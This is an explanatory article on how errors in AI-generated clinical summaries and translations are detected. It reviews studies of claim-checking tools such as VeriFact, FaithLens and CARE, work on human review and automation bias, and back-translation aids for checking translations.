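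A clinician then reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the inserted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Across the study, the models almost always kept the diagnoses tentative, so they were restating the record faithfully. The harm came from the earlier step, which had added to the chart a possibility that no doctor had raised.

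### Marking inferences and flagging doubts

One option is to let a system make inferences but require it to label them. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, argue that clinical software should distinguish observed facts from inferred ones, and missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. They work for a company that builds such software and offer no experimental results. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of mental health inferences from young people's social media conversations, similarly proposes separating what a system observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. Some models in that study gave a symptom a low score when evidence about it was missing, much as the scribes recorded an unasked question as a denial.

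Applied to the cases above, labels might look like this:

| Unmarked note | Marked note |
|---|---|
| 15 pack-year history | Smoked for about 15 years. Amount per day not stated. |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Software suggestion, not stated by the doctor: possible peptic ulcer. |
| Denies black stools | Black stools: not established. The interpreter did not pass on the question. |

The label has to identify who made the inference. The diagnoses that Liu and colleagues inserted were already worded as uncertain, and the clinician still expected some to lead to unnecessary tests. "Possible" shows how sure somebody was, but not that the inference came from a program. The label also has to be carried into the next summary, where it may be cut to save space.

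The other option is for the AI to flag doubts about the source openly, as interpreters are allowed to do. In the cold milk example, it would repeat the recommendation in the summary and ask the doctor in a separate note to check it.

How well this works depends on the kind of doubt. To question the cold milk, a model needs medical knowledge, and many models in the Mount Sinai results missed such errors even when prompted to find them. A model that flags too much would also make the useful warnings easy to miss. Interpreter errors should be easier to flag, because software that can process both languages can compare the two versions of a sentence without deciding which treatment is right. It could flag that the clinician said six hours and the interpreter said four. The warning would have to appear before the patient went home, though, because the finished note would already have the correct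 dose.

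## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

Checking a summary by hand requires rereading the source, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary, so developers use software to compare the two. Most of these programs split the summary into claims, find the parts of the source relevant to each claim, check whether those parts support it, and combine the results.

### One summary and five claims

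Take an invented hospital record:

> Monday, nurse: Short of breath since last night. Uses a blue inhaler at home.
>
> Monday, doctor: Known asthma. No fever. Start prednisolone 40 mg once a day for five days.
>
> Tuesday, doctor: Breathing easier. Ibuprofen set off an attack last year, so she must not take it.

A model produces this summary:

> The patient has asthma and came in with shortness of breath and a fever. The doctor prescribed prednisolone 40 mg once a day. She lives alone.

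| Claim | Closest passage in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She has asthma. | "Known asthma" | Supported |
| She was short of breath. | "Short of breath since last night" | Supported |
| She had a fever. | "No fever" | Contradicted |
| The doctor prescribed prednisolone 40 mg once a day. | "Start prednisolone 40 mg once a day for five days" | Supported |
| She lives alone. | None | Not addressed |

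The claim about the fever is a distortion, and the claim about the living arrangement is an addition. The record supports the other three of the five claims, so the summary scores 60%. Such a score helps a hospital compare two products, but to protect this patient, the software should flag both faulty claims for someone to check.

Splitting matters because the summary's first sentence contains two correct claims and a false one, which a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide. An LLM usually does the splitting and can introduce errors of its own. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests together with the conditions they had ruled out. From this the LLM extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

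A claim that the LLM fails to extract is never checked. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well LLMs split clinical notes into facts and found large differences. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

### Why shared words are a poor test

Older automatic scores count words. The best known, ROUGE, measures how many words or runs of words two texts share. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example of an error this misses. A news article reported that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. A summarizer wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898". Every word of that sentence is in the article, so a count of shared words gives it a perfect score. Rewording a doctor's "dyspnoea" as "short of breath" would score zero because the two share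 no words, although they mean the same thing.

Durmus and colleagues asked people to judge whether summary sentences were faithful, then measured how well several automatic scores matched those judgments. The table gives the correlations.

| Automatic score | CNN/Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, counting single words | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Entailment model | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Question answering (FEQA) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

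ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was of some use on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries because they copied much of their wording, but it was useless on the BBC summaries, which were mostly in new words. LLMs also write mostly in their own words.

### Entailment, questions and judges

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. These three outcomes correspond to the three verdicts in the asthma example.

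The entailment model in the 2020 comparison did badly, probably because such models had learned to rely on shared words too. One article reported that staff at a hospital in Wrexham were under "considerable pressure" while ambulances waited outside. According to its summary, inspectors had rated a ward there "inadequate" and found patients at risk of harm. The model gave the summary an entailment score of 73%.

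FEQA, Durmus and colleagues' method, hides a phrase in a summary sentence, writes a question to which that phrase is the answer, and has a second model answer the question from the source. For the asthma patient, the question might be "What dose of prednisolone did the doctor prescribe?" Both texts give 40 mg, so the claim passes. A summary of a football report named Dean Marney as one of two players who could return from injury, but the answer from the article was Ross Wallace.

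The researchers inspected 100 questions by hand and found that the answering model had behaved correctly on 78. The scoring also penalized correct answers that were worded differently, such as "Donald Trump" for "the President of the United States Donald Trump". FEQA's correlation of 0.32 was clearly higher than those of the other scores but still weak, and Durmus and colleagues advised having people make the final evaluation.

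Many newer systems use an LLM as a judge. The LLM receives the claim and the relevant passages and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It can recognize "dyspnoea" and combine facts from several notes, which the older methods did poorly. But it costs more to run and may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the summary. The studies below all tested judges and other detectors on summaries; translations need separate checks.

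### VeriFact and the clinicians

VeriFact uses an LLM judge to check a summary against a patient's whole record. An LLM splits the summary into claims and splits the record into facts in the same way. For each claim, the software searches the record for the facts closest in meaning and wording and passes up to 50 to the judge. The judge labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason.

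One summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split it into 30 claims and found support for 27. According to the summary, doctors put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nursing notes, they did it for a procedure. A busy reader would easily accept this kind of false reason. VeriFact also found no mention of vomiting in the source.

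The third rejected claim was that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact labelled it "Not Supported" because none of the retrieved facts mentioned it. By the study's definitions, the label should have been "Not Addressed", and Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact often confused the two. The judge also receives only the facts that the search retrieves, so it can reject a claim because the search missed the right note. Agreement with clinicians rose as the researchers increased the number of retrieved facts from 5 to 50, and was still rising at 50.

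To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients written by an LLM and by doctors. (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) updated the released dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, to match the published study, and it has 13,070 statements.) Three clinicians labelled each statement, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. The table gives the results for the LLM's summaries.

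| Agreement | Short claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Between two clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Between VeriFact and the clinicians' vote | 88.8% | 92.7% |

The final published figure for VeriFact is slightly higher, at 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, based on agreement rates of 92.7% for VeriFact and 88.5% for clinicians. But VeriFact's rate is for sentences and the clinicians' is for short claims. The comparison also favours VeriFact because it was measured against a vote of three clinicians, while clinicians were measured against each other. A vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so anyone will agree with it more often than with a single clinician.

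A rough calculation of how much this matters assumes that clinicians choose between only two labels and make mistakes independently. If two clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims, each must be right about 94% of the time and would match the majority vote of three colleagues about 93% of the time. For sentences, a clinician would match the vote about 90% of the time. On these assumptions, VeriFact did about as well as a clinician, slightly worse on short claims and slightly better on sentences.

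Clinicians agreed far less about errors than about correct claims. When at least one of the three had labelled a short claim "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. If the three had split two to one on every such claim, the figure would have been 33%, because only one of the three pairs would agree. Overall agreement was high mainly because most claims were plainly correct.

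VeriFact also did worse on summaries that doctors wrote. Even with the two negative labels merged into one, it matched the clinicians' vote on only about 79% of claims. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes, and Chung and colleagues expect the same difficulty when a doctor edits an LLM's draft. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it will not catch a mistake copied from the record.

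### A smaller detector that explains itself

Running a large LLM on every claim is expensive, so some researchers train small models just to check claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict and a short explanation. During training, the model received a reward if its explanation helped an ordinary small model reach the right verdict.

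Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 sets of claims, including claims from news and meeting summaries. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector can't score well by calling everything faithful. FaithLens averaged 86.4 and GPT-5.2 86.1. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 and FaithLens are best regarded as equal, since GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 sets and FaithLens on four, with one tie. Splitting claims into smaller ones raised FaithLens's average only from 86.4 to 86.6. FaithLens's low cost would appeal to a hospital, and a model of its size can run on the hospital's own computers, so patient records need not leave the building. But none of the 12 sets came from patient records, so a hospital would have to test FaithLens on its own notes first.

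FaithLens gives only two verdicts, so the asthma patient's fever and her living alone would both count as hallucinated. A doctor would want to know that the record contradicts the fever but leaves open whether she lives alone. FaithLens's explanation could include this. However, Si and colleagues graded explanations only where the verdict was correct, and a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could lead a doctor to delete something true.

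### A significant gain that a reader would miss

Developers also use entailment scores to decide whether a product change has made summaries more faithful. In *Faithful by Design*, Robert Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. He then repeated the task with related research abstracts added to the prompt, and used an entailment model to score all the summaries against the trial records.

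The average entailment probability of a sentence rose by 0.0125, from a starting value between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the model. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The pairs were also not fully independent, because nine came from each trial and shared the same added abstracts.

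A second score, which is easier to interpret, is the share of sentences that the entailment model rated more likely than not to be supported. It rose by 0.013, or 13 sentences in every 1,000. In eight-sentence summaries, that is about one more sentence rated as supported in every ten summaries, which a doctor reading both versions would be unlikely to notice.

The entailment score may not track the errors that matter most. Williams, the study's only annotator, rated 51 of the original summaries by hand on six aspects of faithfulness, each from 1 to 3. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, even though the prompts had prohibited outside information. These ratings had almost no correlation with the entailment score (−0.058).

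Williams explains that a plausible claim can score well if nothing in the record contradicts it. A good entailment model should give such a claim a low score, because the record doesn't entail it. The result may therefore reflect the small model he used more than entailment in general. With only 51 summaries, a weak positive correlation is also possible. Either way, a developer who relied on this score could make a product look more faithful without removing the additions.

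### Most alarms are false when errors are rare

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if most sentences are supported by the source. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported sentences that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported sentences that it does not flag.

Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes they examined were hallucinated. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 sentences from those notes.

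| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 13.2 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| Supported sentences | 49.3 | 936.0 | 985.3 |
| All sentences | 62.5 | 937.5 | 1,000 |

The detector catches about 13 errors and raises 49 false alarms, so only 21% of its flags are right. A doctor can still find all but one or two of the errors by reading about 62 sentences instead of 1,000. But a doctor who finds nothing wrong with four out of five flagged sentences may start to ignore the flags.

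Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about ten, and 57% of flags would then be right. The accuracy of the flags depends just as much on how many sentences are unsupported. If 12% were unsupported, about the share that the detector in the Epic evaluation flagged, 71% of the original detector's flags would be right.

As in the Epic evaluation, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector works. The detector in the table classifies 94.9% of sentences correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 98.5% correctly.

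### Checking in the other direction

None of the checks so far would detect that the asthma patient's summary leaves out the warning about ibuprofen, because they examine only the claims in the summary. To find omissions, the software has to check whether each statement in the source belongs in the summary and whether it is there, which are the two questions Lin and colleagues asked.

| Statement in the record | Important? | In the summary? | Result |
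|---|---|---|---|
| She must not take ibuprofen. | Yes | No | Omission |
| Prednisolone 40 mg once a day for five days | Yes | Partly | The duration is missing. |
| Known asthma | Yes | Yes | No error |
| Uses a blue inhaler at home | Depends on the reader | No | Open to dispute |

Software can find the answers for the third column with much the same methods as before, but with the two texts swapped. For the second column, it also needs a guide to what is important, such as the past summaries that Lin and colleagues used or the clinicians' lists of key facts in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*. A doctor has to spend time on such a list for every case.

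### What CARE guarantees

Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the software flags a sentence. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits how often errors go undetected. Its main setting is designed to ensure that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries contain an unflagged, unsupported sentence.

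The threshold comes from a set of calibration documents. GPT-5 first labels every summary sentence in them as supported or unsupported, and these labels serve as the correct answers. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then judges each sentence five times, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported, and the software averages the five results. Finally, the software tries different thresholds and picks the lowest one that satisfies

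(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

where *n* is the number of calibration documents and *k* is the number that still have at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. Adding 1 to *k* allows for the worst case, in which the next document is also a failure.

With 99 calibration documents and invented counts, the choice might look like this:

| Flag sentences that score at or below | Documents with an unflagged error (k) | (k + 1) / 100 | Low enough? |
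|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 31% | No |
| 0.4 | 19 | 20% | No |
| 0.5 | 14 | 15% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7% | Yes |

CARE would choose 0.5, because 0.7 would flag more sentences than the target requires.

The guarantee applies only if new documents come from the same population as the calibration documents. If a hospital changes its note templates or moves CARE from the clinic to intensive care, it has to recalibrate. The 15% is also an average over all documents, so the rate could be 5% for short records and 40% for long ones. If fewer than 15% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence before any flagging, a system could meet the guarantee without flagging anything.

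In tests of CARE on five kinds of medical text, an average of between 5.7% and 12.8% of summaries contained an error it didn't flag, which was within the limit. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences. Its published averages imply that between about a fifth and a half of those flags were correct, depending on the kind of text, so false alarms are common in practice too.

The method's guarantee can hold even with a poor detector, but the doctor then has more flagged sentences to read. On summaries of hospital stays, CARE flagged 13.5% of sentences when GPT-5-mini scored them and 61.2% when an entailment model did.

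For omissions, CARE shows the doctor source sentences whose scores meet two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. It has to calibrate the two together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added one for absence, CARE failed to show between 19% and 50% of the omissions. They instead list the possible pairs of thresholds in advance, from lenient to strict, and test them in order until one fails. CARE then uses the passing pair that gives the doctor the least to read.

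For omissions, CARE instead guarantees with 95% confidence that the average share of a document's omissions it fails to show is at most 15%. This guarantee requires at least 19 calibration documents, because even a perfect record on 18 could occur by luck more than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5.4%).

| Source | Average length in sentences | Sentences shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 2.1 (26%) |
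| Consultations | 52.0 | 15.2 (29%) |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115.3 | 71.4 (62%) |
| Multiple notes for a discharge summary | 358.5 | 235.8 (66%) |

This shortlist is useful for short sources, but for a discharge summary the doctor would have to read two-thirds of the record, which is hardly better than checking by hand. Even then, CARE missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents, depending on the dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the share of omissions missed, so CARE can still miss two or three in a document with 20.

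### How far clinicians agreed with the labels

CARE's guarantees concern errors as GPT-5 labelled them. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently mark 46 documents to find out whether doctors would label the same errors as GPT-5. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two of the three kinds of text. It omits the X-ray reports because they contained too few errors to be informative.

| Label | Between the clinicians | Between GPT-5 and the clinicians |
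|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences, consultations | 99 | 97 |
| Unsupported sentences, consultations | 80 | 56 |
| Omissions, consultations | 72 | 66 |
| Supported sentences, hospital stays | 98 | 97 |
| Unsupported sentences, hospital stays | 44 | 48 |
| Omissions, hospital stays | 85 | 80 |

As in the VeriFact study, people agreed almost perfectly about correct sentences and much less about errors. In the summaries of hospital stays, one clinician marked 12 sentences as unsupported and the other marked six, but they agreed on only four. In the consultations, GPT-5 caught only about half of the sentences the clinicians marked as unsupported.

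CARE still performed fairly well against the clinicians' own labels, flagging 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. However, it missed 6.7% of the omissions in consultations by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's, and the second figure is over the 15% limit. These results come from 15 documents, most of which were also used to calibrate CARE.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are also closely related and may make the same mistakes. In the consultation summaries, the clinicians marked 19 sentences that GPT-5 had accepted, and GPT-5-mini gave seven of them a perfect score. No threshold could flag those seven without flagging every sentence. Bedi and colleagues recommend calibrating on clinicians' labels where possible. This keeps GPT-5's mistakes out of the threshold but can't improve GPT-5-mini's scores.

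In a test of CARE, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE's flags visible, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The 79.0% includes every omission CARE showed, even if the clinician did not act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

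## What human reviewers catch and miss

With or without a tool such as CARE, most hospitals rely on a person to read the output before anyone uses it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found the clearest agreement on this safeguard. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells practitioners to "thoroughly review and verify" AI-generated notes before signing them. Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" such content before it enters the record. The documents differ on which errors reviewers should look for.

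*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review may work less well on an LLM's errors, which tend to come in fluent, sensible sentences. Speech recognition often produces phrases that make no sense in context, which a reader notices at once.

Some direct evidence on LLM drafts comes from *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write documents themselves. Seventeen doctors completed the work, using six simulated patient records. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

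| Document | AI draft, unedited | Written by a doctor | AI draft, edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing improved the drafts. The edited drafts also scored higher than the doctors' own documents, but in the main analysis the difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. Each case had a single rater, and an overall score can't show which errors the doctors removed and which they left.

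### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a trial posted as a preprint in October 2026, counted errors by type. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, they started from a draft by an open-weight LLM running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones.

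Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. The table shows what happened to two kinds of error.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed or corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

If the errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 1,000 trials. The errors may not have been independent, since the model could have misread the same abbreviation in several drafts, but the difference is still large enough to take seriously.

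The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential. With 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families in the two groups also understood the child's care about equally well at follow-up (difference in scores −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

Yesil concludes that doctors skim past plausible but false expansions. That is the most likely explanation, but the figures only measure what remained in the documents, so a doctor might also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it didn't matter. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and its analysis did not include about a quarter of the randomized children.

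A hospital that tracked only edits would have missed the problem. Even with an 83% editing rate, doctors can overlook a wrong drug name, because correcting a comma counts as an edit. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the signed documents and look for errors that remain.

### Why some errors are easier to notice

Take an invented chart entry for a child with a scratched eye:

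> Antibiotic drops OD for 5 days. Return if vision gets worse.

"OD" can stand for the Latin *oculus dexter*, the right eye, which is what the doctor here meant, but some doctors use it for "once daily". Three faulty drafts would each require something different of a reviewer.

| Error | In the draft | What the doctor has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "See a neurologist in two weeks." | Nobody arranged this appointment. |
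| Wrong expansion | "Antibiotic drops once a day for five days." | "OD" meant the right eye. |
| Omission | No advice about worsening vision | A sentence is missing. |

The neurologist is a new subject, which makes a reviewer wonder where the appointment came from. A doctor who has just seen the child can answer from memory.

The doctor has no such reason to question the wrong expansion, because an instruction about the drops is expected there and "once a day" is a normal one. To catch the error, the doctor has to recall the exact instruction or look it up. The same is true of many distortions, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

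An omission leaves no text for the reader to question. *For the record* explains that finding one means noticing that something is missing, rather than correcting what is there. To do that, a reviewer has to know what the document should contain, whether from memory, a checklist or the chart itself.

Knowing the patient helps with this but can also get in the way. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses online discussions among clinicians. One, who worked in inpatient rehabilitation, had received a well-written but uninformative AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the medicines doctors had started but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had had a seizure, or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

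The doctor who signed that summary probably knew the answers. Someone who already knows why a patient takes a drug may not notice that a bare list of medicines leaves out the reason, but the next clinician has only the list. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common the problem is. A hospital could check by asking a colleague who has never met the patients to read a sample of signed summaries and write down every question they leave unanswered.

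Reviewers can also create omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first without and then with an AI draft. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited drafts 4.23, and the doctors' own notes 4.03. The doctors apparently cut some material that the raters considered useful, though the loss was small and a shorter note may suit some readers better.

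### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The clearest estimate of this bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms.

The researchers chose a suggested category for every mammogram and showed it to the radiologists, who believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

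| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

A doctor checking a summary can look up the dose in the chart, whereas reading a mammogram requires judging an ambiguous image with no answer to look up. That should make the bias easier to overcome with summaries. But nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and a summarizer that makes a serious error once in 50 documents gives its readers much less reason to stay alert. Fluent, confident text plausibly makes the bias worse, according to the review, which found no study that had tested this directly.

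### Fewer edits and more errors at NYU Langone

In a quality improvement study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, Small and colleagues compared how doctors edited AI-written and doctor-written accounts of the same 100 hospital stays. The study did not randomize patients. Ten trainee doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each account. They received the accounts in random order without being told whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

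On average, the trainees changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, making 200 comparisons in all. The table shows which version they thought had fewer false statements.

| Which edited account had fewer false statements? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The doctor's | 52 (26%) |
| The AI's | 19 (9.5%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |

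In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the doctor's account, the reviewer judged it only slightly better. The senior doctors attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The study did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

William Small, who led the study, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". Automation bias may well have contributed, but the study can't show that it did. The senior doctors judged only the edited accounts, so nobody knows how many errors each version contained before editing. If the AI's drafts started with more false statements, equally careful editing would still have left more of them.

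The drafts started out worse at least partly because the tool used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that couldn't take in a whole record. Instead, it summarized each note, then each day, then the changes between days, which Small and colleagues found often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The three-minute limit may also have inflated the number of errors that remained.

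The editing percentages are hard to interpret too. Each is the number of characters a trainee changed divided by the length of the longer version. The AI's accounts were longer (282 words compared with 226), so the same amount of editing produces a lower percentage. The two groups did not differ significantly in total characters changed.

Character counts also don't reflect importance. Suppose a 2,000-character summary reads "no fever" when the patient had a fever. Deleting "no" and the space after it corrects a dangerous error but changes only 0.15% of the text. Rewriting a clumsy but accurate paragraph might change 20%. A low editing rate can therefore mean that the draft was good, that its errors were short, or that the reader missed them.

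### Links from each claim to its source

Since the study, NYU Langone and Epic have added a link from every fact in an AI summary to the clinical note it came from. A doctor who doubts "once a day" can open the note and see "OD" without searching the chart.

The best evidence on such links comes from Duke University, where Gao, Balu and colleagues tested an LLM that searches a patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion. They did five with the tool and five with the record alone, in random order, and none of them knew the patients.

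The tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with the tool and 9.7 without it, a 37.6% reduction. Senior doctors, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, scored the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. On all three, the tool's answers were at most half a point worse, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

This shows that people can work faster with a cited summary without an obvious loss of quality. It doesn't show that the citations helped them find errors, because the comparison group had no AI summary. People may have saved time only because they had less searching and writing to do. A better test would give two groups the same summaries with the same planted errors and show the citation links to only one group.

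Smaller studies leave the same gap. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot with linked summaries for heart failure patients. Physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians found it easy to click on a sentence and see its source, but the researchers call for further validation.

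Links also save time only on the claims somebody checks. The Epic summaries described earlier contained about 60 factual units each. At ten seconds per link, checking all of them would take ten minutes, more than three times as long as the NYU trainees had for editing. Most doctors would check a few, probably the ones that looked wrong. The incorrectly expanded abbreviations in the children's trial didn't look wrong, so links might not have changed that result much. Software could help by choosing which links a doctor must open, such as those for doses, allergies and expanded abbreviations.

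### Checking a translation through back-translation

A doctor who speaks only English can't review a Spanish translation by reading it. One aid is back-translation, in which software or a second translator translates the Spanish back into English so the doctor can compare the result with the original.

The method can reveal an error, hide one or invent one. These examples are invented.

| English original | Spanish translation | Back-translation | Result |
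|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take it with food. | *Tómelo con comida.* | Take it with food. | The doctor sees a real error. |
| Call us if you feel blue. | *Llámenos si se siente azul.* | Call us if you feel blue. | The doctor misses a real error. |
| Call us if he has a cold. | *Llámenos si está constipado.* | Call us if he is constipated. | The doctor sees an error that isn't there. |

In the second example, the software translated "blue" as the colour. Spanish speakers don't use *azul* to mean sad, so a depressed patient might not realize that the instruction applies to them. Translating the sentence back word for word restores the original exactly, so the doctor concludes that the translation is perfect.

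In the third, the translation is fine for a family from Spain, where *constipado* means having a cold. The back-translation introduced the mistake, and a doctor who trusts it might reject a good translation or replace it with a worse one.

Using a better model for the back-translation doesn't necessarily solve this. An LLM may turn a clumsy or ungrammatical Spanish sentence into clean English that conveys the intended meaning. The doctor then reads a clearer version than the patient will get. Asking for a literal back-translation that keeps any odd wording should reduce this kind of repair but makes false alarms more likely.

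The doctor also has to decide which differences between the English versions matter. "Call the clinic" may come back as "phone the clinic", which is harmless. But "for up to five days" may come back as "for five days", which could lead a patient to keep taking a painkiller after the pain has gone.

### Quality scores and what physicians did with them

Another aid is quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation without a correct translation to compare it with. Developers typically train such a model on translations that people have rated. It then predicts how people would rate a new translation, given the source sentence.

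A score is quick to read and doesn't require a second translation. But it doesn't show the doctor what is wrong and, like the similarity scores described earlier, can miss an omitted "not".

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared two aids for physicians, one based on quality estimation and the other on back-translation. They gave physicians emergency department discharge instructions with machine translations and asked whether they would show each translation to a patient.

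Quality estimation made physicians better at accepting good translations and rejecting bad ones. Back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which quality estimation alone missed.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose eight of ten translations are safe and two are dangerous. A physician who rejects all ten catches both dangerous ones but relies on the software poorly, because rejecting the eight safe ones leaves those patients without usable instructions. A physician who accepts the eight safe translations and one dangerous one makes nine correct decisions instead of two, but misses a dangerous translation.

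Back-translation probably did better on harmful errors because it lets physicians use their medical knowledge. They can't interpret a small drop in a quality score, but they know that "take it with food" is wrong for a drug that needs an empty stomach. A hospital could reasonably use both, screening out poor translations with a score and checking the rest with back-translation. The experiment simulated the decision using the translation systems of the time, so its error rates wouldn't apply to current ones.

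### Asking the same questions of both texts

Comparing two long English texts is tedious, and a tired doctor can easily miss a changed word. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) developed a more focused check in *AskQE*. An LLM writes questions about the facts in the source, then answers each one twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output. Answers that differ point to a possible error. FEQA checked summaries in much the same way.

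If a translation of the ibuprofen instruction in the first section turned the five-day maximum into a minimum, the check might produce this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen should the patient take? | 400 mg | 400 mg |
| How long should the patient take it? | No more than five days | At least five days |
| What should send the patient to hospital? | Black stools | Black stools |

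The second row shows the doctor where the problem is and what the patient would read. A single quality score would not.

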